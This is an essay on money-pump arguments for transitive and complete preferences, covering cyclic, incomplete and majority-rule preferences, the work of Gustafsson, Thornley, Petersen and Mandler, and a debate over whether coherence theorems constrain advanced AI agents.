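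Backward induction recommends accepting at every stage, and accepting ends the offers, so the argument doesn't need the doubtful assumption about trust after mistakes. Suppose Mr S. could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. He would still be rational and would accept C. He would foresee this at the second offer, so refusing B would be irrational. That contradicts the supposition, so at least one of the first two refusals must be irrational. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without having chosen irrationally. Refusing the second offer must then be irrational, so he would accept B. He would foresee this at the first offer, so refusing A− would be irrational, which contradicts the new supposition. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational.

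The same method works on a cycle of any length. The dean first offers A−, then every other option in the order of the cycle, and the agent's last choice determines each earlier one. The loss can also be large if Mr S.'s preferences stay cyclic as he gets poorer, because the dean can then add offers before these. If Mr S. expects to end up with A−, he would rather take C at a slightly higher price, and if he expects to end up with that, he would rather take B at a higher price still. In Gustafsson's extended version, the agent pays over a million dollars at the first offer, although Gustafsson regards any payment as enough for the argument.

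Apart from backward induction and the assumption that anyone with a strict preference would pay some small amount to satisfy it, the argument has three main premises:

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
2. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. This is decision-tree separability.
3. If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

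### Paying for what one could keep

One objection to applying the first premise is that Mr S. could not really have kept A. He can't make his later self refuse C, so paying is the best he can do at the first offer. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given Mr S.'s preferences. But he criticizes the preferences themselves, because only their cyclic structure prevents Mr S. from keeping A.

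The argument's premise, that exploitability is a sign of bad preferences, is hard to state without also condemning reasonable preferences. Suppose a woman who prefers more money to less receives an endless series of offers, each giving her a dollar more than the last. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay an extra dollar. Each offer looks worth accepting, yet accepting them all leaves her worse off than refusing the first. If she could be exploited in this way, exploitability would not be a sign of bad preferences.

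Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require her to accept every offer. If it did, she would foresee at the first offer that she would accept them all and end up with a loss, so she would refuse. But wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. The premise must therefore be only that paying an exploiter is irrational, not that every failure to get the best available outcome is. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that showing Mr S. could have done better is not enough to show that he is irrational.

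### Resolute choice

Mr S. could also decide at the start to refuse everything the dean offers, and then do so. This is resolute choice, in which an agent follows its plan even where it would otherwise choose differently. A resolute Mr S. keeps A without paying anything. The second premise excludes this defence, because under it he may consider only A and C at the third offer.

Gustafsson's main argument against resolute choice is that it is unclear how Mr S. could refuse C at that point, since he prefers it to A. If he changes his preferences when he adopts the plan, he escapes exploitation by giving up the cycle, which is what he should do according to the money-pump argument. He might instead make himself unable to accept C, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. But the original problem does not include this option, and if it did, the dean could make it too expensive to use.

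The remaining possibility is that he still prefers C but refuses it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a person's preferences are supposed to reflect everything he cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier suggests that refusing is justified because following the plan leaves Mr S. better off than if he had never adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is no longer relevant by the third offer, when the alternative to A is C.

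The replies about changed preferences and lost abilities are convincing, but this last one is not decisive, because the argument against cycles works only if we judge each choice separately. Someone who does so will call Mr S.'s final refusal irrational. Someone who judges whole plans by their results will see nothing wrong with it, since by Mr S.'s own preferences a plan that ends with A is better than one that ends with A−.

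Arif Ahmed, another philosopher, proposes a weaker policy called self-regulation. Under this policy, Mr S. avoids, where possible, any option that might lead to an outcome he would not have chosen from the full list of outcomes. A− is such an outcome, since he prefers A both to A− and to everything he likes less than A−. He therefore refuses the first offer, accepts B at the second, and pays nothing. Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction still shows that this refusal is irrational. He also describes a pump that works on self-regulating agents.

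Suppose Mr S. will get one of the three contracts by a draw with equal chances. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave him alone for a small fee. If Mr S. refuses, the dean will offer him, after the draw, the contract he prefers to the one he drew, for twice the fee. Mr S. would accept, trading A for C, B for A or C for B. So he can expect an equal chance of each contract less the single fee if he pays now, and the same chances less the double fee if he doesn't. He would not have chosen either prospect over the free draw, so self-regulation gives him no reason to avoid one rather than the other. He therefore pays the single fee, though he could have had the draw for free by refusing both offers.

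Some money-pump arguments avoid the question of plans by having the agent face all the offers at once. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that parallel objections apply to these versions too.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

Mr S. might say that he prefers A− to B in general, but prefers B to "A− when I could have kept A". He would then refuse the first offer without needing a plan. As the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out, the pump depends on preferences being so coarse-grained that past trades don't affect later ones. Defenders of transitivity also redescribe options. When someone values an option differently at two times, Davidson and colleagues count it as two options, which removes an apparent violation of transitivity.

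Gustafsson limits redescription with a rule, close to Broome's, that treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that rationality requires indifference between A− and "A− when I could have kept A". Mr S. can foresee at the first offer that he will not end up with A for free, so he should regard the opportunity to keep A as a sunk cost, a loss that no longer bears on what to do. On this view, it is irrational to pay for what one could keep for free if one would rather have the money, but it is also irrational to care about being exploited for its own sake.

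This restriction on what a rational person may care about is open to doubt. Many people resent being cheated, and not only because they lose money. This resentment is not obviously irrational. If it is rationally permissible, the pump does not work on people who feel it strongly enough.

### Whether the offers have to be real

Few people will meet a dean like this one, but the third premise makes this irrelevant, on the ground that whether someone is rational should not depend on which situations she happens to face. The premise also protects the argument from examples in which cyclic preferences have good effects, since Gustafsson does not claim that they are generally harmful. But a person with cyclic preferences then has little practical reason to change them if she is confident that nobody will try to exploit her.

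The situation does have to be possible, and for some cycles it seems not to be. In an example of Broome's, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. We can still call his preferences transitive if we distinguish "home when the alternative is Rome" from "home when the alternative is mountaineering". But suppose he also prefers mountaineering to "home when the alternative is Rome". His preferences are then cyclic, but nobody can offer him that last choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, the alternative is no longer Rome. Gustafsson replies that what the man may rationally care about is the cowardice, so we should describe "home when the alternative is Rome" as staying at home without being a coward. Someone could offer him a choice between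 that and mountaineering.

### Cyclic choices that nobody can exploit

Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), discuss three runners who race in pairs. A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. To see that this is possible, suppose the runners get independent scores and the higher score wins:

- A always scores 3.
- B scores 2 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4.
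- C scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4.

A beats B with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. B beats C if B scores 5, or if B scores 2 and C scores 1, so the probability that B beats C is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. A gambler who wants to back the winner should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Suppose she has bet on A against B, and someone offers to move her bet to C for a fee. She refuses, because C isn't running. She might pay to switch races and bet on B against C, which raises her chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.64. No other race gives her a better chance, so she then stops paying to switch.

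Her choices of runner are cyclic, but she ranks the bets transitively by their chance of winning. Backing A against B and backing A against C are different bets, and it is clearly rational to distinguish them. The example therefore shows that cyclic choices can come from transitive preferences, not that cyclic preferences are safe. Bar-Hillel and Margalit similarly end by suggesting that perhaps only choices are ever intransitive.

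Their cases of regret are more difficult. Consider three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

The gambles offer the same chances of the same amounts. But suppose a person also cares about what she would have won with the other gamble, and two chances of being $100 ahead matter more to her than one chance of being $200 behind. A pays $100 more than B in two states and $200 less in the third, so she chooses A over B. For the same reason, she chooses B over C and C over A.

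Bar-Hillel and Margalit hold that the money pump does not apply here either, because the value of a gamble depends on what the person rejected to get it. They are right if it is rational to care about regret, because "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are then different options, as with the bets on runners. Otherwise the two are the same option, the person's preferences are cyclic, and the Upfront Money Pump applies. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, likewise treats choice as essentially comparative and concludes that some intransitive preferences are rational.

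Mr S.'s case is different, because the value of a full professorship to him doesn't depend on which contract he turned down. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that cycles have drawbacks when they arise from comparing options on several dimensions. One is the money pump, and another is that whoever decides the order of comparisons can decide the result. The dean can make Mr S. choose B by having him compare A with C first, which eliminates A, and then C with B. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that a simple rule of comparison may still save enough effort to be worth an occasional cycle, much as rounding is worthwhile in arithmetic. This is a good defence of using such a rule, but not of every preference the rule produces. It also does little to defend Mr S.'s use of the rule, since he has only three contracts to compare and would save little effort.

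### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

The Upfront Money Pump needs a strict preference at every step, so it does not work against some intransitive preferences. In another version of Gustafsson's sugar example, the coffee drinker cares only about taste. She is therefore indifferent between one lump and two, and between two lumps and three, but prefers three to one.

Davidson and colleagues thought that someone with preferences like these would trade the best option for the worst through a series of swaps, each of which she is indifferent to. The drinker would give up three lumps for two, then two for one. But an indifferent person can also refuse a swap, so an exploiter has to give her a reason to accept.

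Suppose one lump of sugar is free, two lumps cost one cent and three cost two cents. The drinker now prefers one lump to two, because they taste the same to her and one lump is cheaper. She prefers two lumps to three for the same reason. But she prefers three lumps to one if the better taste is worth more than two cents to her. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies.

This conversion assumes that any souring breaks a tie, so that if X ∼ Y and Y− is a souring of Y, then X ≻ Y−. The assumption is a special case of transitivity, so anyone who doubts transitivity may also doubt it. Gustafsson replies, as in the case of the trips to Austin and Boston, that indifference that persists after a small souring is as exploitable as a preferential gap.

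In 2010 he published an extension of the money pump that does not use this assumption. A wheel stops on red, blue or green, and the colour determines how many lumps the drinker gets.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

She prefers G1's cup to G2's on red and is indifferent between their cups on blue and green. By a dominance principle, a rational agent prefers one gamble to another if the first is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. So G1 ≻ G2. Likewise, G2 ≻ G3 because G2 is better on green, and G3 ≻ G1 because G3 is better on blue. These preferences form a cycle that an exploiter can use. The same table works for any preferences of the form A ≻ B ≽ C ≽ A, which covers every failure of transitivity that does not involve a gap.

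If the colours are equally likely, however, all three gambles give the same chances of one, two and three lumps, so a drinker who ranks gambles only by those chances will be indifferent between them. She would have to reject the dominance principle and accept that G1 is no better than G2, although it is never worse and sometimes better. The extension therefore depends on the dominance principle, though many people would find it harder to reject that principle than to give up her preferences over cups.

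G. F. Schumm's earlier attempt (1987) used dimensions in place of events. His agent compared objects on three dimensions and had the same intransitive pattern of preference on each. Critics objected that few agents have such preferences. Gustafsson's version seems to need only one such pattern, because the same three options reappear in every event. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, questions this advantage and makes two objections.

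The milder one concerns probability. The exploiter chooses the wheel, but the drinker forms her own view of how likely each colour is. If she is certain that the wheel won't stop on red, the dominance principle no longer gives her a reason to prefer G1 to G2, and the cycle disappears. This is not a serious problem if the third premise is correct, because the argument then needs only one possible situation in which she thinks each of the three colours has some chance.

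Mongin's main objection is that preferences may depend on the event. He imagines a rock climber considering Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061). She doesn't know what condition she will be in next year. If it is excellent, she will find the three climbs equally dull, and if it is mediocre, equally horrendous. If it is fair, she will care about the difference in height, and will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others. A cycle of bets needs at least three strict preferences between outcomes across the events, and she has only one.

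The exploiter could use a coloured wheel instead of the agent's condition, but Mongin replies that the agent would still be uncertain about her condition. There would then be nine possible states, one for each combination of colour and condition, and the colour alone would not determine her preferences. He concludes that the extension is valid but limited in scope.

A defender can again appeal to the third premise. If the climber's preferences are intransitive when she is in fair condition, we can imagine that she already knows she will be in fair condition and only the wheel is uncertain. The extension then works as before. This answer is weaker on another reading that Mongin considers, in which her stated preferences are averages over all the conditions she might be in. Removing the uncertainty about her condition might then also remove the intransitivity that the exploiter relies on.

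## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

The Upfront Money Pump works because the agent strictly prefers accepting to refusing at every step. An agent with a preferential gap often has no preference either way, so an exploiter needs a different scheme. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses a wedding album and a Fabergé egg as an example. Suppose a woman owns her wedding album (A) and a dealer owns the egg (B), and let A− be the album less a dollar. She prefers A to A− (A ≻ A−), but has a preferential gap between A and B (A ∥ B) and between A− and B (A− ∥ B).

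The dealer offers her the egg for the album. She knows from the start that if she accepts, he will offer her the album back for the egg and a dollar. She may accept the first offer, because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and she may accept the second, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album less a dollar. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an album she already had. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

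Her preferences permit this loss but don't force it, since she can refuse either offer without going against them. The scheme is also a poor one for the dealer, because if she accepts the first offer and refuses the second, he has given up a Fabergé egg for wedding photographs that are worth little to him.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first swap. If she makes both swaps, she knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free, which is irrational. If her preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then only the egg and A− are available and she prefers neither to the other, so it must be the first. But whether the first choice is rational can't depend on what she will do afterwards. So giving up the album is irrational even if she goes on to keep the egg.

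The result is a principle of precaution, which says that an agent should not pass up X for a later choice in which she might take a souring of X and the alternative is no better than X. A woman who follows this principle keeps her album and is safe from the first pump. But in Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, following the principle leads her to pay. She again holds A, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

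| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−: she keeps the album and pays $1 | the dealer makes offer 2 |
| 2 | A−−: she keeps the album and pays $2 | the dealer makes offer 3 |
| 3 | B: she swaps the album for the egg | the dealer makes offer 4 |
| 4 | B−: she swaps the album for the egg and pays $1 | she keeps A |

Assume that none of these payments is large enough to close the gap between album and egg. She uses backward induction:

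- At the fourth offer she has a gap between B− and A, so she might choose either.
- At the third offer, refusing could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, or with A, which is no better than B. Precaution tells her to accept B.
- At the second offer, refusing would therefore leave her with B. She has a gap between A−− and B, so she might choose either.
- At the first offer, refusing could therefore leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which is no better than A−. Precaution tells her to accept A−.

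She pays a dollar to keep an album she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers. Unlike the first pump, this one forces the loss, provided she has to follow the precaution principle. Gustafsson shows, with a proof like the one for the Upfront Money Pump, that the argument doesn't depend on her staying rational after a mistake.

The argument shares several premises with the argument against cyclic preferences, including decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. It doesn't require the assumption that anyone with a strict preference would pay a little to satisfy it, but it adds five other assumptions.

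| Extra principle | Content |
|---|---|
| Insensitivity to souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options. |
| Symmetry | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. |
| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to pass up X and later choose a souring of X over an alternative, knowing all the choices in advance. |
| Rational decomposition | If an agent has rational beliefs and preferences but makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational. |
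| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. |

The first two ensure that the gaps are wide enough for the pump. The other three, together with separability, yield the precaution principle.

That principle looks doubtful if she is certain how she will choose. If she always breaks ties in favour of eggs, for example, she can give up the album in the first pump without any risk of paying to get it back. Gustafsson answers that he makes no assumption about her expectations in his derivation, so her certainty does not affect it. He thinks the objection would succeed only if it were irrational for her to depart from her tie-breaking rule, and separability excludes that.

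### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes a tie-breaking rule of this kind, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the woman swaps her album for the egg, she has turned down A, so she keeps the egg rather than choose A−. This doesn't go against her preferences, since she has no preference between the two.

The policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. If she refuses the first offer, she has turned down A−, so she will not accept A−−. She may then accept the egg at the third offer. If she refuses it, she will not accept B− afterwards, and she keeps the album. She therefore ends up with A or B and pays nothing. Once she can predict this, she has a cautious reason to refuse the first offer, because refusing cannot lead to anything worse than A− and may lead to A.

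Thornley proves that such a policy never makes an agent choose an option over one it strictly prefers, if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what it will be offered and can use backward induction. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between X and Y. With foresight, it does so only if at least one of X and Y is not worse than A. Suppose also that the policy makes it choose Y even though X ≻ Y. The policy must have excluded X because A ≻ X. But then A ≻ Y by transitivity, so both options are worse than A, and the agent would not have passed up A. An agent without foresight could find that the policy excludes everything on offer.

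Thornley was answering a common claim in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. None of the theorems he examines proves this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states which preferences an expected-utility function can represent, and isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that agents with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that are certain to lose, but these arguments restrict beliefs, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does identify undominated policies with those that maximise expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments, which have premises that one can reject.

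### Petersen's result

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result by having the agent compare whole plans. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this. Opportunism is the stronger property, and the only one of the two that the Single-Souring Money Pump threatens.

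His choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts. In the first, which he takes from Bradley, the agent eliminates every plan that it strictly disprefers to another, then every plan that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and so on until it can eliminate no more. For instance, if X ≻ Y, Y ∼ Z and X ∥ Z, the agent eliminates Y and then Z, although it prefers no available plan to Z. The second part breaks ties by excluding any remaining plan that was worse than a plan available earlier.

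In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the woman starts with three plans, which end in A, B and A−. She eliminates the plan ending in A− because she prefers A to A−. If she then swaps the album for the egg, A is no longer available, so the plans ending in B and A− both pass the first part of the rule. The second part still excludes A−, because it was worse than A, which was available at the start.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic. The agent's preferences must be Suzumura consistent, meaning that no closed chain of weak preferences includes a strict one, but they don't have to be transitive. When the agent knows all the choices it will face, the result holds whether it follows the plan it now likes best or uses backward induction. The result extends to decisions that involve chance if the agent's preferences stay stable and its plans specify what to do in each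 contingency. If the agent doesn't use backward induction, the probability of each event must also be independent of what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen also shows that the tie-breaking part of the rule is essential, because backward induction with the first part alone can still lead to a dominated outcome.

These theorems put no limit on the size of the decision problem, so Thornley's policy isn't restricted to small examples. But they don't cover agents whose preferences are both incomplete and cyclic, and such agents may exist. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, finds failures of completeness and transitivity together in its data, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model that allows incomplete preferences to cycle.

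### Keeping what one has

Economists had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose intransitively without harming itself. In his later book, Mandler describes how the agent avoids harm by keeping what it has unless an offer is clearly better, which is the same policy as in the case of the film and concert tickets. The woman keeps her album because the egg is not clearly better. If she trades only for things she strictly prefers, and her strict preferences are transitive, any series of trades leaves her with something she prefers to what she had at first, so she can never end up with A− in place of A.

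She doesn't need to remember past offers to follow this policy, but she may miss some gains. Suppose the dealer offers her the egg for her album, and will then take the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. If she judges each swap separately, she refuses the first and never gets the dollar. Petersen's rule avoids this, because she would compare the plan of making both swaps with the plan of keeping the album.

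Keeping the status quo also explains some behaviour that economists have treated as irrational, such as the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Mandler regards this effect as a consequence of rationality. *Choices without preferences* similarly separates the theory of what people prefer from a theory of how they implement incomplete preferences. One way to implement them is to follow a conservative policy like Mandler's, and another is to settle a gap arbitrarily and then choose consistently with that decision. On this account, whether someone with incomplete preferences can be exploited depends partly on how she chooses when her preferences leave the matter open.

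### The replies of 2023

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Thornley's post, *There are no coherence theorems*, that an agent with no preference between two options will not object to swapping them, so an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump. He concluded that this argument and the Complete Class Theorem together make a coherence theorem. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy will object if a swap would leave it with something worse than what it turned down earlier.

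Yudkowsky's second reply was that a rock also avoids dominated strategies, because it has no preferences at all. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is not dominated and that nobody could describe as maximising expected utility. Another commenter, who thought completeness reasonable, asked for a realistic example of a capable and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Someone else described an agent that ranks one basket of apples and bananas above another only if the first has at least as many of each, and that breaks ties by Thornley's policy. This agent is not much like a rock, since it has many preferences and acts on them. But it is still a toy example, and the request for a realistic system is fair if the question is what advanced AI will be like, though it has no bearing on whether the theorem exists.

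Other commenters pointed out that an agent following Thornley's policy has to remember the options it passed up, foresee the ones to come and stick to its rule, while an agent with complete preferences can ignore its history. Thornley accepted that avoiding dominated strategies requires more assumptions, either about preferences or about knowledge and planning.

One case tested Thornley's assumption that strict preferences are transitive. An agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. When it can have either A or C for free, it sometimes takes C. Suppose instead that A costs a penny, and that an agent who takes C can then pay a penny to swap it for B and another penny to swap B for A. The agent foresees that if it took C, it would make both swaps and end up with A, two pennies poorer, so it pays one penny for A at the start. Offers available only after taking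 C thus lead the agent to pay to avoid C. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the agent doesn't pursue a dominated strategy, because it doesn't strictly prefer any available outcome to the one it gets.

But if the agent doesn't know about the later trades, it may take C when A is free, then make both trades and pay two pennies for something it could have had for nothing. Thornley said he had become less confident that advanced AI systems would know their future offers. That may be a reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

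### Whether the policy completes the agent's preferences

Several critics argued that the policy protects an agent only by removing the gaps in its preferences. An agent that commits to choosing B over A− seems to have formed a preference for B. John Wentworth made a similar objection to Petersen, saying that the agent picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Wentworth and David Lorell had already argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

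This is partly true. Suppose a person with a gap between apples and oranges makes two choices. The first is between an apple and an orange with ten cents, and the second is between an apple with ten cents and an orange. If she takes the plain apple and then the plain orange, she ends up with one of each, but she could have had the same fruit and twenty cents. Petersen's rule therefore excludes this pair of choices. Complete and transitive preferences could not produce it either, if she likes money and judges each choice separately. Taking the apple first would mean that she ranks it at least as high as the orange with ten cents, and so above the plain orange. Taking the orange second would mean that she ranks it at least as high as the apple with ten cents, and so above the plain apple, which contradicts the first ranking. A person with complete preferences could choose any of the pairs that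 the rule allows.

But the same person may favour apples on one occasion and oranges on another, and Petersen shows that no complete ranking predicts everything she might do. Offered an apple with ten cents, a plain apple or a plain orange, she may choose either the apple with ten cents or the orange. A complete ranking can allow for this only if it ranks those two equally. It then implies that she prefers an orange with ten cents to an apple with ten cents, although she might choose either. A commenter on Thornley's post suggested, as a compromise, describing such an agent as drawing a utility function at random before each decision problem and then following it. The agent's choices then look complete within a problem, and the incompleteness shows only across problems.

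Whether that counts as completing one's preferences depends on what a preference is. If preferring B to A− means reliably choosing B over A−, then the woman who has given up her album does prefer B, the egg, to A−, at least for now. Thornley suggests a more demanding definition, on which an agent that prefers B also takes opportunities to make B more likely. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but that doesn't mean it ranked hay above water when it chose a direction.

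Petersen also considers options that the agent did not foresee, where it may lose some of its freedom to choose either way. He proves that the agent can still choose freely among options it cannot rank against each other, as long as there is nothing it strictly prefers to any of them. He also shows that there are at least as many such options as there are "comparability classes", which are groups such that the agent can rank two options exactly when they are in the same group. This second result applies narrowly, because many gaps in preference don't sort options into such groups. For example, the woman cannot rank the egg against the album, but she might rank the egg with a million dollars above both.

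### The premise in dispute

Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule both violate separability, because the woman's choice between B and A− depends on whether she passed up A. Gustafsson considers an agent who reasons that she must keep the egg, since otherwise her first choice would have been irrational. He objects that the album is no longer available, so having passed it up is a sunk cost and should not matter to her.

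Defending cyclic preferences by appeal to resolute choice also required rejecting separability, but rejecting it is much less objectionable here. To stick to his plan, Mr S. had to refuse a contract that he strictly preferred to the one he held. The woman only has to choose between two options when she prefers neither. Her preferences don't settle that choice, so something else must, and if she may flip a coin, it is hard to see why she may not consult her memory.

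If she follows the policy reliably, she also knows she will never pay for what she could have kept. Gustafsson would still call it irrational for her to give up the album, but his only ground would be a precaution against a loss she is certain to avoid. The case for completeness is therefore weaker than the case against cycles. This also affects the other axioms of expected utility theory, because Gustafsson's later arguments, including the one for full transitivity, rely on completeness.

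*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) answers the argument that useful AI systems will be unexploitable and must therefore maximise utility. It cites a rule like Thornley's, but adds that a utility function can also rank whole histories, including the agent's own actions. An agent that never chooses an option worse than one it turned down might then count as a utility maximiser, if "A− after passing up A" is a different outcome from A−. Gustafsson would reject that distinction, because he thinks rationality requires indifference between the two. Without some such restriction, we can predict very little about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it avoids dominated strategies, because a utility function over histories can represent almost any behaviour.

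## How majority rule over three dimensions produces a cycle

Money-pump arguments start with cyclic preferences. An agent can form such preferences by using majority rule over dimensions, which means preferring X to Y if X is better than Y on more dimensions than it is worse. This rule can produce a cycle even if the agent ranks the options transitively on every dimension.

Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, gives an example in which someone scores the work of three philosophers, A, B and C.

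| Dimension | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Counting the wins pair by pair gives A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A:

- A ≻ B, because A is deeper and funnier.
- B ≻ C, because B is deeper and more elegant.
- C ≻ A, because C is more elegant and funnier.

Even if A scored ten million for depth, C would still beat A, because the result depends only on which score is higher in each dimension. Adding up the scores would put A first. Each philosopher keeps the same scores in every comparison, so the cycle doesn't depend on regret or any other effect of the rejected option. That is why Muñoz thinks "better than" could be intransitive even if a thing's value never changed with the alternatives.

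### Why the majorities don't chain together

A different pair of dimensions forms the majority in each comparison. Depth and funniness favour A over B, while depth and elegance favour B over C. Only depth is in both majorities, so it is the only dimension certain to favour A over C, and one dimension out of three is not a majority.

Brandt and Frank (2026), in *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete*, show that every majority cycle of three options from three rankings, one per dimension, has the same structure. In the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, each ranking disagrees with at least one comparison, because a ranking that agreed with all three would itself be cyclic. No two rankings can disagree with the same comparison, because the majority would then reverse it. Each ranking therefore disagrees with exactly one comparison, and each option wins its comparison by two dimensions to one.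 The ranking that disagrees with C ≻ A must be A ≻ B ≻ C, the one that disagrees with A ≻ B must be B ≻ C ≻ A, and the one that disagrees with B ≻ C must be C ≻ A ≻ B.

Majority rule needs at least three dimensions to produce a cycle. With two, an option wins on more dimensions than it loses only if it is better on at least one and worse on neither. The strict preferences are then the same as under the unanimity rule, which never produces a cycle.

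Requiring a larger majority makes cycles rarer but does not rule them out. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine an agent with twelve equally important dimensions who prefers one option to another if it wins on at least eleven. Even this strict rule can produce a cycle with twelve options. Number the options from 1 to 12, and suppose that each dimension ranks them in that order but starts at a different number, going back to 1 after 12. Option 1 then beats option 2 on every dimension except the one that starts at 2. Option 2 beats option 3 in the same way, and so on until option 12 beats option 1. With fewer than twelve options there can be no cycle, because each of the twelve dimensions must reverse at least one step of the cycle, and the rule allows only one dimension to reverse each step.

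### From voters to dimensions

The example adapts a voting problem that the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described in 1785. One third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third ranks y above z above x, and the rest rank z above x above y. Two thirds of the group then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Majority preferences can therefore be cyclic even if every voter's preferences are transitive, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits the observation to Condorcet, but Muñoz says that Condorcet's colleague Jean-Charles de Borda discovered it.

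In a well-known argument for majority rule, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that has four properties. It gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, and treats both options alike. The fourth property is that gaining support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favor.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, replaced voters with dimensions. He argued that people who base their preferences on many criteria can be expected to have cycles, and he had observed such cycles in an experiment. Since a utility function requires transitivity, he concluded that utility theory cannot represent many people's economic preferences even approximately.

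May also denied that transitivity follows from what a preference is. Nurmi explains in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* that May took a preference for A over B to mean that a person offered those two options, in a given setting, is more likely to choose A. Her choices between A and B and between B and C don't logically determine her choice between A and C, so only observation can tell us whether her preferences are transitive. This is correct if preferences are dispositions to choose, but transitivity could still be a requirement of rationality. Nurmi goes further and denies that rationality always requires it. He imagines an evaluator who ranks three universities by publications, teaching and external impact, and gets a cycle when combining the rankings by majority rule. He considers this a natural way to combine them if the three criteria matter about equally.

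Majority rule is less natural for dimensions than for voters. Fairness between people calls for equal votes, but it gives no reason to weigh depth and funniness equally. Majority rule also ignores how much deeper one philosopher is than another, which an agent may know. Muñoz himself calls the rule much more reasonable for voters than for values.

There is also no obvious way to count dimensions. Suppose the evaluator splits depth into originality and rigour, and both rank the philosophers A ≻ B ≻ C. A still beats B, and B still beats C, but A and C now tie, with two dimensions favouring each. The split removes the cycle without any change in the philosophers, although the preferences remain intransitive.

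Majority rule is easier to justify when an agent knows only the rankings. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice who wants to buy a computer and consults several consumer magazines. She knows too little to weigh their reasons, so following the majority is sensible. But she may find that most magazines rank model A above B, most rank B above C, and most rank C above A.

### How often cycles occur

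There are six ways to rank three options, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to rank them on three dimensions. The cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A requires three particular rankings, one on each dimension, which can be assigned to the dimensions in six ways. The reverse cycle can arise in another six ways. If all 216 combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

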